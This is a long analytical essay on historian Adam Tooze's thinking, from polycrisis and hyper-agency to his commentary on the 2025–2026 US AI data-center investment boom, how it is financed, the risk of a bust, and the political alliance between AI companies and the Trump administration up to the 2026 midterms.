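# Adam Tooze on the AI investment boom, data centers and the US-China contest over chips

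## Who Adam Tooze is and how he reads the present

Adam Tooze is an economic historian at Columbia University who also comments on current affairs in a newsletter, a podcast and a newspaper column. His academic work covers war, economic power and financial crisis since 1900. Since 2023 he has often discussed artificial intelligence, mostly who pays for the data centers, who decides how fast they are built, and why the US and Chinese governments both care so much about the chips inside them.

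### Career and books

Tooze grew up in Heidelberg, earned his first degree in economics at Cambridge and finished a doctorate in economic history at the London School of Economics in 1996. He taught history at Cambridge for 13 years and at Yale from 2009 to 2015, where he also co-directed International Security Studies, according to his official Columbia University biography, *Adam Tooze*.

Tooze's first book, *Statistics and the German State* (2001), explains more about how he works than his second, which made his name. It is a history of how officials and economists built figures that everyone now takes for granted, such as national income. In *On thinking in medias res*, a long interview from the summer of 2024, Tooze compares such a figure to a car's speedometer. People made it, but the driver can still learn something true from it because the wheels drive it. His second book, *The Wages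 of Destruction* (2006), follows the Nazi regime's attempt to harness the German economy for conquest. Writing it trained him to look at armament as a state project run by people watching a rival's numbers. He describes planners in Berlin in 1938 who sensed that they were losing an economic race, and then someone produced a table that put Germany far behind Britain and France.

Tooze learned to look for American financial power while writing *The Deluge* (2014), on the First World War and its settlement, since the war left the victors in debt to the United States. In *Crashed* (2018) he traced the 2008 crisis along chains of credit, from private banks to the governments that had to rescue them. The central episode of *Shutdown* (2021), his book on the pandemic, is the near-collapse in March 2020 of the market for US government debt, on which the dollar system depends. Tooze (2026), in *"Apocalypse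 Now" in the Treasury Market?*, still calls that episode the most underrated shock in modern financial history.

The last two books cover events that had only just ended, or were still going on, when he wrote about them. In *Adam Tooze*, McNamee's profile for *Kirkus Reviews*, he says historians are "amateurs about the present," so he set out to learn from the financial people on Twitter, who have billions of dollars at stake in what happens next. His commentary on AI still shows their influence. He knows bond markets and arms races well, and relies on others for the technology.

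### What counts as his view

Tooze makes his longest arguments in his newsletter, *Chartbook*. In its numbered essays, he is often still working out what he thinks. He told the World Economic Forum (2023) that he needs a space to reflect and face fears, and that writing *Chartbook* gives him one. On *Ones and Tooze*, a Foreign Policy podcast that began in 2021, he and the magazine's deputy editor, Cameron Abadi, discuss two data points a week, one from the headlines and one from anywhere. He has written a monthly column for the *Financial Times* since October 2022.

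*Chartbook* also sends out links issues, which are poor evidence of what Tooze thinks because they consist mostly of other people's articles, charts and pictures. The issue of 29 September 2026, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, opens with a news article on data-center spending. Tooze picked the headline, estimates and prose, but they are all other people's work. Tooze (2026) opens another issue, *Top Links 1273 AI price shock*, with a single line of framing, which says that the AI build-out is driving serious inflationary pressure in the United States. That line can count as his own view, unlike the excerpts around it.

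### Polycrisis

Tooze became known outside his field for the idea of the polycrisis. He once wrote that he had coined the term, but in *Polycrisis* he recalls that he came across it in 2017 in remarks by Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, who had taken it from the French complexity theorist Edgar Morin.

Tooze's *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022), his first monthly column, sets out his basic idea that shocks of different kinds interact and together overwhelm people more than they would one by one. His example was a recent panic in the British bond market that had brought down a government. The market was already nervous about a huge energy subsidy bill, and because the Bank of England was getting rid of bonds it had bought during Covid-19, so market discipline over the budget explains only part of the panic.

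In *Polycrisis revisited* (Chartbook 407, 2025), Tooze repeats a fuller definition of polycrisis that he worked out in 2023. He uses the word to convey how much the shocks differ from one another, but he also argues that they coincide because they accumulate and amplify one another from within. He takes the word's popularity as a sign that confident talk about where history is heading had begun to sound facile. In *Polycrisis & the critique of capitalocentrism* (Chartbook 343, January 2025), he calls the idea underspecified and "a weak theory". He thinks it is useful because it keeps reminding its users of the gap between the theories they inherited and the world in front of them. Together, the two essays describe shocks with no single common cause and observers who no longer trust their own theories.

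Tooze rejects the idea of a single systemic crisis of capitalism. In the 1970s, he argues, a communist, an ecologist and a worried conservative could each blame one thing (late capitalism, growth or an excess of entitlement) and so imagine one sweeping cure. He thinks neither the single cause nor the single cure is plausible any longer. He knew that Marxists would object. A critic in The Brooklyn Rail (2023) quotes his answer that sophisticated Marxists had themselves given up one-cause theories by the 1960s, and that a convincing Marxist account today would have to be one of "complexity and polycrisis". The critic was unimpressed and thought the whole argument reflected the outlook of a technocratic elite.

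Tooze also distinguishes a polycrisis from an interregnum, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for a time when the old order is dead and the new one cannot yet be born. He dislikes the image of birth because it implies that the disorder is temporary and that a new order is already on its way. He also objects to assuming that a successor will emerge in the work of Giovanni Arrighi, the world-systems theorist who saw one dominant power after another take its turn at the center of capitalism.

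### Hyper-agency

After a lecture at the New School in New York in November 2024, Tooze grouped the responses he had heard. Some people held that Marx, Gramsci and Karl Polanyi had already explained crises of this kind. Others credited Louis Althusser and Stuart Hall, who wrote of "overdetermination", the idea that an event has many causes and none of them is the root. Tooze has more sympathy with J. K. Gibson-Graham, the joint pen name of two feminist scholars, who argued in the 1990s that hardly anyone delivers such an account because writers keep returning to a single main cause. But he disagrees with their hope that a looser picture of capitalism would reveal more room for radical change, because he thinks it reveals more room for catastrophe.

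Tooze uses the phrase "hyper agency" without formally defining it. It appears in a passage about new sources of catastrophe, alongside environmental blowback and the emptying-out of public debate, and just after a mention of runaway oligarchic wealth with Elon Musk's name in brackets. Eight months later he explained that he had been gesturing at a sense of being in outer space, "beyond gravity". He seems to mean that a few people now hold so much power that the forces that used to restrain leaders, above all the bond market, no longer restrain them. In 2022 bond traders had brought down a British government. In 2025 financial commentators were waiting impatiently for Treasury investors to punish Donald Trump, and Tooze admitted that a big sell-off would be a relief for many people like him, because they could go back to talking about deficits.

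The shift made him doubt "polycrisis," the word he is best known for. It describes impersonal forces, and by September 2025 he felt that it no longer suited the general situation. "Netanyahu is not a pandemic," he wrote. He thought an analyst sometimes has to name people and their plans. But he saw a danger in that too, because a story about networks of powerful people can easily become a conspiracy theory. He concluded that no single method is right and that one has to choose case by case and give reasons.

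Markets may also constrain the US government more than Tooze feared. In August 2026 he reported that long-term yields were surging across the rich world, the dollar was falling and an unprecedented intervention by the US Treasury was not working. That is hard to reconcile with a government beyond the reach of markets, and it suggests that hyper-agency describes a phase, or a mood among observers, better than a lasting condition.

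### The complaint that it explains nothing

In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Cant (2025) gives an academic version of the main objection to the concept, that it appears to explain everything but replaces structural explanation with a mass of empirical detail. The Marxist historian Perry Anderson made a similar criticism in a long 2019 review of three of Tooze's books. He complained that they plunge the reader into events without explaining what caused them, and he blamed Tooze's liberal politics.

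Tooze accepts part of the criticism. He says he does have a problem with structure, but so should everyone, because history is still producing new structures and nobody can watch it from outside. In his view we all think from the middle of things, Marxists included. This is why the concept of polycrisis is deliberately weak. Using an irritating, incomplete word stops people from settling too early on a master cause, and by his account anyone who has "figured it out" is not experiencing polycrisis.

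This is a persuasive defense of polycrisis as a warning label, but it gives less support to the causal claim inside the label. If shocks amplify one another "from within", they must be part of some system. When his interviewer pressed him on this, Tooze could offer only a "fragmentary" or "partial" whole, and he granted that some would call this dodging the responsibility. Cheap credit, chip rivalry and a disorderly White House may well reinforce one another, but nothing about AI follows from the word polycrisis, so he has to show each link with its own evidence.

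### Against consoling history

If the present is as new as Tooze believes, the past is a risky guide to it. In *Against historic normalization* (Chartbook 477), Tooze (2026) argues that people facing uncertainty turn to historical stories with reassuring endings, which nobody examines because nobody states them. People who warn of fascism are invoking a force that was defeated. Those who cite the nuclear arms race are invoking a danger that governments managed and a Cold War that the West won. Those who predict a "middle-income trap" for China, in which a developing country stops catching up with rich ones, imply that the old ranking of nations will return.

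He finds support in what people leave out. They talk more readily about a new fascism than about the Holocaust, and about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. He asks whether anyone would bring up these stories so lightly if their conclusions were truly nightmarish. He accepts that a hopeful story can rally allies to a fight they might win, but says it makes them underestimate the danger and, above all, its novelty.

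The argument fits some comparisons better than others. Many people invoke the 1930s because they know how that decade ended, and Tooze offers no way to tell those who find the comparison comforting from those who are frightened by it. The argument still provides a good test for any analogy, which is to write down how the earlier period ended and then ask whether anything in the present makes a similar ending likely.

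Tooze still draws comparisons. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of one of his columns, Tooze (2026) rejects the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, then turns immediately to *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's satire on nuclear deterrence. A few months earlier, in *Alien v. Predator or MAGA meets AI* (2026), he had told students in Beijing that AI resembles the atomic bomb in one very general sense, because people keep developing a technology that may transform the world although they cannot calculate the consequences. When bond markets became unstable that August, he cited March 2020 to show that a breakdown in the Treasury market was more than hypothetical.

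In the 2024 interview Tooze regrets the pages of *The Deluge* in which he played at being a hard-nosed liberal of the 1920s, and calls that sort of thing a historical Disneyland. Yet he also says that the US central bank could not have acted as it did in 2020 without the experience of 2008, which is a strong case for learning from history. He is not simply being inconsistent, because in practice he takes a mechanism from the past, or a contrast with it, and tries not to assume that events will follow the same course. He never quite states this rule, and his use of films makes it less clear, since a film like *Dr. Strangelove* also comes with a plot and an ending.

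### How AI came in

AI was a late addition to this way of thinking. Asked in 2024 whether the technology was overhyped, Tooze said he did not know. He had been asked so often that he had drawn a polycrisis diagram for the question. AI could upend routine office work if it succeeded, but if it disappointed, share prices could collapse while jobs survived. The January 2025 essay that introduced hyper-agency mentions Musk but not AI. By that September, Tooze had given AI a psychological role, taking up a remark by the *Financial Times* columnist Gillian Tett that talk of AI lets chief executives look past present damage to a future of hyper-growth.

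In Chartbook 477 Tooze lists the steps in his series. He starts with polycrisis and "neoliberal order breakdown syndrome", a label for the distress of managers and experts who can no longer make sense of their world. Next come violence and hyper-agency, then what he calls Mar-a-Lago Stockholm syndrome. He first names AI at the fourth step, the "malign coincidence" of Trump's movement and the AI build-out. After that he lists "Trumpite futurism", which means taking Musk's space business seriously, and "Alien v. Predator". The order is thematic (the hyper-agency essay is older than the one he puts first), and it shows that he came to AI through powerful people and a disordered state rather than through the technology itself.

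"Alien v. Predator", written for the 250th anniversary of the United States in July 2026, tries to give polycrisis a more graphic image, that of a crossover film in which monsters from separate series meet. Tooze casts China's enormous growth as one monster and war-making middle powers such as Russia as another. The United States is more a place than a character, a Gotham City from which both Trump's movement and AI have emerged. Tooze writes that AI is the one to watch among the powerful things loose in that city.

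The companies are building data centers. An AI data center holds thousands of specialized chips, wired together so that they can work on one AI model at once. Training a model, or getting answers from it, takes an enormous number of simple multiplications. The most advanced chips do more of them at the same time and use less electricity for each, so a builder limited to older chips needs more chips and more power for the same work. Even the most advanced chips draw a kilowatt or more each, often around the clock, and with cooling included, a large site can use as much electricity as a city.

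## The AI investment boom and the risk of a bust

At the start of 2026, American AI companies planned to spend about $650 billion on capital investment that year, mostly on data centers. Abadi (2026), in *Is This What an Economic Bubble Looks Like?*, asked Tooze which earlier industries had invested on this scale. Tooze calculated that the spending was about 2 percent of the United States' $30 trillion GDP. That share was in the range of earlier American technology booms, though a little below the railway booms of the 19th century and far below wartime spending or the Japanese real-estate boom of the 1980s.

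### The boom as a stimulus

Tooze agreed with Abadi that the spending works like a fiscal stimulus. In Keynesian economics, business investment and government spending can both give the economy a push from outside. A company that builds a data center pays contractors, the contractors pay their workers, and the workers spend their wages elsewhere.

The $650 billion planned for 2026 is 2.2 percent of a $30 trillion economy, but its contribution to growth depends on how much spending rises from the year before. If spending stayed at $650 billion a year, it would add nothing to growth after the first year. Tooze described a rise from half a percent of GDP to 1.5 percent and then to nearly 2. Since 1.5 percent is $450 billion, the 2026 plan added about $200 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP.

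Part of that increase goes abroad. Some of the data centers are in other countries, and national accountants subtract imports from GDP, so a server imported from Taiwan adds nothing to American output. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. The table below is only an illustration, and assumes that a fifth of the spending goes to sites outside the United States and that half the value of the equipment is imported. The right-hand column uses Van Nieuwerburgh's later figures for the five largest spenders, whose capital expenditure (capex) rises from just over $400 billion in 2025 to more than $800 billion in 2026.

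| | February plan | September projection |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in capex from 2025 to 2026 | $200 billion (0.7% of GDP) | $400 billion (1.3%) |
| After removing sites abroad | $160 billion (0.5%) | $320 billion (1.1%) |
| After also removing imported equipment | $107 billion (0.4%) | $213 billion (0.7%) |

Even the smallest of these numbers matters in an economy that normally grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, and it leaves out later rounds of spending by workers and suppliers. But some of this activity may only replace other activity. In his links issue of 29 September 2026, Tooze reprinted Commerce Department figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. In the first seven months of the year, private spending on data-center construction was about $9 billion higher than a year earlier, while all other private construction was about $46 billion lower. The figures do not show how much of that decline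 came from data centers competing for electricians, materials or credit.

The boom also coincides with heavy government borrowing. In *Global imbalances* (2026), Tooze points out that the United States has never run such a large budget deficit with relatively full employment. When few workers are idle, extra demand tends to raise prices more than output. This fits the later links issue on an AI price shock, which Tooze opened by blaming the build-out for serious inflationary pressure.

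A government can time a stimulus for a slump, but companies usually cut investment in one. In February Tooze called AI investment "exogenous", meaning that it came from outside the ordinary business cycle. By July he was describing a boom that generates its own credit. If rising share prices and easy loans keep the spending going, a fall in the markets would remove the stimulus just when the economy needed it. A cut in spending from $800 billion to $600 billion would take 0.7 percent off GDP, before allowing for imports and foreign sites.

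### The railway comparison

Tooze's ranking of AI below the railways may not last. Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications.

He multiplies the cost of a campus that draws one gigawatt of power, about $41 billion, by the 183 gigawatts he expects companies to complete by 2032, which gives $7.5 trillion. Most of the rest of his total would be money spent by 2032 on another 118 gigawatts due to open later. Investment by the five largest spenders equals roughly 2.7 percent of GDP in 2026, so spending would have to keep rising for years to reach his average. Tooze was judging one year's plans, while the higher ranking depends on a forecast that would be wrong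 if there were a bust.

Tooze has also called AI the only Western investment boom to rival the scale of the investment behind China's growth. The comparison is loose, since total investment in China has run at around two-fifths of GDP.

An essay in Fortune (2026) put AI spending at 2 to 3 percent of GDP and gave a darker account of the railroads, as a boom that ended badly. Tooze's warning about consoling history applies to the usual consolation that railway investors lost their money but the country kept the track. Track can last for decades, but chips, which account for much of the cost of an AI campus, lose their value far sooner, so a bust would leave less behind.

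### From cash to debt

Tooze's account of who is paying for the boom changed considerably within a year. In September 2025, he wrote in *Malign coincidence* that the hyperscalers, the companies that build computing capacity on the largest scale, had plenty of money of their own and that more would "pour in" if they needed it. He named Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In February 2026, he told Abadi that the money was coming from the companies' cash and from various kinds of private credit, which are loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets.

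In his July essay for the American anniversary, Tooze added bonds sold to a broad group of investors and, at the core of the industry, "massive amounts of circular financing". In circular financing, AI companies and their suppliers invest in one another and the money returns as orders. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

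The companies' accounts support most of this change. The research group Epoch AI fitted trends to quarterly figures for Tooze's four hyperscalers and Oracle, from the spring of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their capex grew by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in, grew by about 23 percent. Capex therefore rose by 38 percent a year relative to cash flow. On these trends, it overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, going from 72 cents for every dollar of cash flow a year before that point to $1.38 a year after it.

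Van Nieuwerburgh also expects capex in 2026 to exceed operating cash flow for the first time. Tooze's remark about internal funds was therefore fair in September 2025 but out of date within about a year. He was right that more money would come. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds. But he was not especially early in noticing the shift. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees already described a move from cash flows to debt.

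*Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, uses a standard diagram to explain why this matters. A company's own cash is its cheapest source of money, and the cost stays flat until the cash runs out. The company then has to raise money from outside, and the cost rises with the amount it needs. Interest rates that hardly mattered to the hyperscalers in 2024 can now affect how much they build. By this measure, the companies building AI are becoming subject again to the discipline of the bond market, which Tooze worried a few very powerful people had escaped.

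Much of the new debt does not appear as ordinary hyperscaler borrowing. In the arrangements Van Nieuwerburgh describes, a developer or an investment fund owns the data center and a hyperscaler signs a long lease. Lenders then advance money against the rent, which they trust because the tenant has a strong credit rating. AI developers with weaker finances get computing power through the hyperscalers and so benefit from that rating too. Investors have begun to finance the chips in the same way.

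### Whether share prices are too high

People use the word "bubble" for overpriced shares, for investment that never earns back its cost, and for losses that spread through the credit system. These need not occur together. Investors can overpay for shares in a technology that later transforms the economy, and a wasteful project does little harm to others if its owners paid cash.

Tooze has said most about prices. In *The malign coincidence revisited*, he wrote at the end of 2025 that on some measures US shares and gold had both entered "bubble territory". He relied on economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They used a statistical test for explosive growth, in which a price moves further and further from its earlier path. Shares and gold had not met the test at the same time in at least 50 years. But the test uses only the path of prices, not estimates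 of future earnings, so prices could also meet it if investors had correctly foreseen an enormous rise in profits.

The *Financial Times* contributor Ruchir Sharma attributed the boom to a flood of spare money. Tooze separated that explanation into five parts, including pandemic stimulus, government deficits and new trading apps, and thought they fitted together badly. He preferred the argument of Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard, that no fixed pool of money is waiting to flow into shares. Investors who expect higher returns pay more for shares, then borrow against the higher-priced shares to buy more. When expectations fall, the process reverses. Tooze concluded that confidence was reinforcing itself, led by small investors and the media.

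His judgments on individual companies are rarer. In September 2025 he called the overvaluation of Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, an "incredible artefact of our times", but he distinguished Palantir from the hyperscalers, so the remark is little evidence of his view of their prices. In *The US economy in May 2026*, Tooze (2026) saw "spectacular cognitive dissonance" in record share prices during a historic disruption to oil supplies. He was criticizing what investors were ignoring and did not try to estimate what the shares were worth.

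### Whether the investment will pay

Tooze has mostly asked questions about whether the data centers will earn back their cost. In September 2025 he wondered what would happen if the hyperscaling turned out to be hype, or if a cheap Chinese rival undercut it. In *The AI boom, China's walled-in-wealth and the financial barriers*, Tooze (2026) writes that the effects of AI may be huge but lie in the future. On that view, the growth so far comes from building the data centers and is little evidence of what their output will be worth.

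Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that a planned $5 trillion of data-center spending between 2026 and 2030 will not pay off, because the cost of running AI models will keep rising faster than revenue. He also thinks the chips may become economically obsolete within two or three years, while the debt used to buy them remains.

The annual cost of the equipment depends heavily on that lifespan. If two-thirds of the $800 billion in 2026 capex buys equipment, that is about $530 billion. Spread over six years, it comes to about $89 billion a year, and over three years to about $178 billion, not counting electricity, wages or profit. Equipment stays economically useful for longer when computing power is scarce, because customers will still pay to use older chips.

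This is why the strength of demand is the best reply to Storm. All five big spenders are still profitable, according to The Decoder, and they have large businesses outside AI. Despite his interest in bubbles, Perkins accepts that revenues are rising rapidly and that demand for computing is enormous. Tooze (2026), in *Top Links 1267 Cracks in the AI boom*, introduced that passage as "great as always", though he put a question mark after "Cracks in the AI boom" in its heading. Circular financing weakens the reply a little, since some of the orders come from companies that are spending their suppliers' money. The investment ultimately depends on whether final users pay enough to cover the cost of equipment that wears out this fast.

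Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, called AI "probably a bubble" in *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026). But he also thought AI was likely to raise productivity significantly, and perhaps transform it. Krugman said he was surprisingly uncertain himself.

### A future in which workers get a fifth

In the anniversary essay, Tooze asks what kind of future would justify so much financial wealth. He reproduces a graph from the BIS's annual economic report in which the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls to 20 percent over the next forty years. He presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and calls it extreme, but says that a bloc of AI interests is working toward it and that investors are betting trillions of dollars on it. He does not explain which assumptions push the share so low.

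In rough terms, if the labor share starts at 60 percent, the owners' share doubles from 40 to 80 percent and the workers' share falls by two-thirds, to 20 percent. The economy would have to triple in size over forty years, growing 2.8 percent a year, just to keep total pay at today's level. If growth were slower, workers as a group would earn less than they do today, while much faster growth could make them richer even as owners pulled far ahead of them.

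Investors could recover the cost of the data centers without such a large shift in income. A 10 percent annual return on Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion is about $1 trillion, or roughly 3 percent of GDP. Replacing the computing equipment every four years might cost another 5 percent. The total, about 8 percent of GDP, is a fifth of the 40 percent of national income that moves from workers to owners in the scenario. Some of that money could come from new output or other companies' profits instead of wages.

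Tooze is writing about rising share prices as well as the cost of data centers, and those prices may well depend on much larger profits. But he does not show how far the labor share would have to fall to support those prices. The BIS scenario is better evidence of how far some economists think AI could go than of what investors need to break even.

### How losses could spread

Tooze, who traced the 2008 crisis through credit links, was fairly calm about this danger at the end of 2025. The BIS economists had found that professional investors were taking money out of US shares while small investors bought them. Tooze thought this reduced the risk to the financial system, as long as the small investors had not borrowed as heavily as hedge funds do. The BIS economists were less comfortable, because small investors tend to buy and sell together and could make a sudden fall in prices worse.

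His reassurance applies to shareholders, but the boom has since come to depend more on lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new arrangements can make risks "more layered, correlated, and difficult to observe". A hyperscaler may report little debt while the separate company that owns its data center has borrowed heavily. If demand for AI disappoints, the hyperscaler may not renew the lease. The owner then loses its rent, and the fund or insurer that lent the money is left with a specialized building and perhaps some aging chips. Many of these owners depend on the same few tenants, so they could get into trouble together.

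The tenants give lenders some protection. A profitable hyperscaler has to keep paying rent under a long lease even if it no longer needs the space, so its shareholders would take the first losses. That protection is weaker when the lease is shorter than the loan or when the tenant is an AI developer that relies on new investment to pay its bills. Tooze's July essay mentions the bonds and the circular deals but does not trace losses through them the way he traced losses through the banks in *Crashed*.

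A crash could also reduce consumer spending, even if every lender survived, because households own stocks. In December 2025 Tooze said most of the gains went to the top 20 percent of American earners. By July he was emphasizing how widely people now own shares. The poorest fifth of Americans hold 15 percent of their limited wealth in stocks, twice the proportion in 1998, and the richest 1 percent hold half or more. Most of the lost spending would probably come from the wealthy.

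### Foreign money and imported chips

Foreigners own a large part of the American stock market, so they would share the losses from a bust. In *Dollar trap or empire by invitation?*, published in July 2025, Tooze explained why they had bought so much of it, though he was not writing about AI. He drew on research by Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri into why America's net debt to the rest of the world grew by more than 40 percent of GDP between 2010 and 2021 while its current account deficit stayed roughly stable.

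Most of the change came from rising US share prices, which increased the value of what foreigners already owned. The researchers considered whether American companies had built up valuable assets that official statistics miss, but thought higher monopoly profits fitted the evidence better. Foreigners own roughly 30 percent of the US corporate sector, so the extra profits are worth about 1.3 percent of US GDP a year to them. Tooze concluded that investors come to the United States because its economy is so favorable to corporate profit. If AI shifts more income from workers to owners, some of the gain will go abroad.

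In an April 2026 essay, Tooze applied a similar argument to the largest American companies, writing that foreign investors did not want to miss out on their returns, whatever they thought of the US government. He also wrote that demand for chips from data centers, most of them American, was large enough to shift the pattern of world trade, most of all in Taiwan and South Korea, where the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung are based. In July he added that the imports were coming mainly from Taiwan and Mexico.

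A country that sells more abroad than it buys has to accumulate claims on other countries, such as currency, bonds or shares. American spending on Taiwanese chips therefore reduces the boost to American growth but also adds to foreign holdings of American assets. The chipmakers do not have to buy AI shares themselves, and much of the money may go into government bonds.

A bust would reverse both flows. If US companies lost $10 trillion in market value, foreign investors with a 30 percent stake would bear about $3 trillion of the loss, and Taiwan and South Korea could lose chip orders at the same time. Savers in mainland China would mostly escape the loss on shares, because capital controls limit how much they can invest abroad. Tooze quotes a report that some investors at a Shanghai finance forum were grumbling about being shut out of the SpaceX share listing.

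## Who steers AI in the United States

The companies behind the data centers depend on foreign engineers, imported chips and a functioning federal government. Donald Trump's second administration made all three less secure in 2025, yet the companies' leaders gathered around him. Tooze wrote *Malign coincidence* that September to explain why. He thought ideology and personal greed were weak motives compared with the momentum of the investment.

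### Two projects in a hurry

As Tooze describes them, the hyperscalers believe that the race for computing power and better algorithms will decide the future within a few years. They think in months and quarters, so a warning that American institutions may be weaker in five years hardly concerns them. Trump's movement is in as much of a hurry. It wants to remake the country's political and cultural institutions permanently, has Vice President JD Vance lined up as the successor, and tells businesses and universities to get used to it. The two groups may share little else, but both think that what happens before 2028 will determine the long-term future.

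Each also gains by leaving the other alone. The companies get a president with few industrial-policy ideas, no commitment to antitrust enforcement and a fondness for tax cuts. Above all, they want Washington and the courts to stay out of their way. Trump gets a boom, which restored Wall Street's optimism after his tariffs and cuts to federal agencies had hurt it. So the most powerful businesses in the world don't seriously resist his trade policy, his visa restrictions or the dismantling of the state, and their optimism distracts other executives from the damage.

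Tooze calls this a coincidence because he thinks neither project needs the other "in a deep, organic sense". By his account, the companies realized around 2023 how much they were about to build. They could not tell who would win the 2024 election, so they hedged by opening up to the right. On this reading, the companies would have raced to build under a Democrat too, and Trump would have attacked the same institutions without an AI boom, though he might have faced more opposition.

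Tooze offers little evidence of what the companies believe beyond the scale of their spending and a casual remark by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. Companies that sign long leases and nuclear power contracts are clearly planning for the 2030s as well. They might also keep quiet because they fear retaliation. Either haste or fear would explain their silence, but frightened companies should speak up once Trump weakens, while companies in a hurry should start courting whoever comes next.

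### The companies he means

Tooze's argument covers the four hyperscalers, with Nvidia supplying the chips. He sees Palantir and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen as products of smaller, more ideological circles lower down in Silicon Valley, and he treats Elon Musk as a separate case. He calls Palantir's cheerleaders "running dogs" and the hyperscalers the "big beasts" that matter. If ideology held the alliance together, its members would share a program, but corporate giants without the ideology can leave when the arrangement stops benefiting them.

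Tooze has not always kept to this distinction. In his July 2026 essay for the American anniversary, "broligarchs" compete over rockets, chips and AI models, and private money and entrepreneurs' egos drive AI. This is closer to a story about a few rich men than to his earlier account of corporations.

Trump's AI policy gave the companies much of what Tooze said they wanted. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the administration's July 2025 action plan promoted faster infrastructure permits and fewer regulatory obstacles. In September 2026 the White House and AI executives agreed on an accord that relies on company-run safeguards, outside audits and board oversight rather than a regulator established by law. Zuckerberg had started the discussions and circulated some of the language. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write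 "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which fits Tooze's description of him as a president who likes big stories.

The AI developer Anthropic, by contrast, clashed with the Pentagon over restrictions involving autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the dispute grew into a fight over whether the government could exclude it as a supplier. In September a federal appeals panel upheld a supply-chain designation against the company. The case makes fear a more plausible motive than Tooze allows, because it showed other developers that the government could act against one company while promoting the industry.

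### Four possible outcomes

Tooze ended the 2025 essay with a two-by-two grid in which Trump's movement could prevail or fail and AI could deliver or disappoint. He declined to label the four boxes but asked questions about two of them.

| | AI delivers | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| **Trump's movement prevails** | How long would the alliance last? | No question |
| **Trump's movement fails** | No question | What would a Democratic comeback look like amid the wreckage of the boom? |

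Tooze thought the outcomes might begin to take shape "as soon as 2026", and the political one did when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. That was a heavy defeat for Trump's movement, but the movement has not yet failed, because Trump still runs the executive branch and the contest to succeed him is open. AI has succeeded as a technology, though investors may still lose money on it. Events have therefore moved toward a combination Tooze did not discuss, in which Trump's movement loses and AI keeps advancing.

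The election also showed a problem with the grid, which treats the two fates as separate. Lavelle and Gearino (2026), in *Democrats Seize Congress, Statehouses in Referendum on the Economy*, attribute the Democratic victory partly to anger over the unchecked spread of data centers, along with high prices and corruption. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that groups that wanted faster AI development spent heavily but gained little. The boom that pleased investors seems to have lost Trump's party votes, although nobody can neatly separate its effect from that of fuel prices or the war with Iran.

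### What voters did to the data centers

Voters were clearest when data centers themselves were on the ballot. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) reports that restrictions won 43 of 44 contests in 10 states, with an average of 75 percent in favor. Democrats also took governorships from Republicans in states with 37 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, according to *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). The new governor of Texas has promised to keep a moratorium until the legislature passes reforms, but Republicans still control both chambers.

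Tooze (2026), in *After the midterms*, wrote early the next morning that data centers had "suffered a devastating reversal". He said that Wall Street analysts were watching Texas because 60 gigawatts of capacity and $200 billion of investment were at stake there. At the $41 billion per gigawatt that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, $200 billion would pay for about five of the 60 gigawatts. Much of the rest is probably proposals that are not yet funded, and a moratorium on those would cost less than the 60-gigawatt figure suggests.

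In 2025 Tooze acknowledged that the midterms might go badly for Trump, but he expected any political obstruction of AI to come from Washington. Much of it came from states and towns, which have a say over construction, tax breaks and electricity rates. His account of a bargain among elites largely left out people who were not part of it.

### Whether the alliance is breaking up

Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, argues in Pearls and Irritations' *The Tech Right and MAGA are heading for a collision* that Trump promised two incompatible futures. His voters want to restore industrial jobs and familiar communities, while his Silicon Valley donors expect AI to make many of those voters economically redundant. Holmes writes that Trump's personality hid this contradiction for a while, but that electricity bills will expose it. He expected some of the loudest protests of 2026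 to come from within Trump's coalition.

Republican candidates pressed Trump for months to make companies pay for their data centers' power. He resisted, and described opponents of data centers as "backwards and poor". Two weeks before the election, he relented. He announced that he had "mandated" that large new data centers generate their own electricity, and suggested that companies pay their host communities. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot* noted that it was unclear what legal force this had.

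Holmes was right about the pressure on the alliance, but the break so far has come from Trump's voters and candidates, who pulled away from the data centers while executives stayed close to Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the Google cofounder Sergey Brin sat with him at a fundraising dinner in October. Holmes's argument that the partners have incompatible visions also weakens Tooze's case less than it first appears to, because Tooze never thought they shared one. A real break would require the companies to oppose Trump, or Trump to seriously obstruct them.

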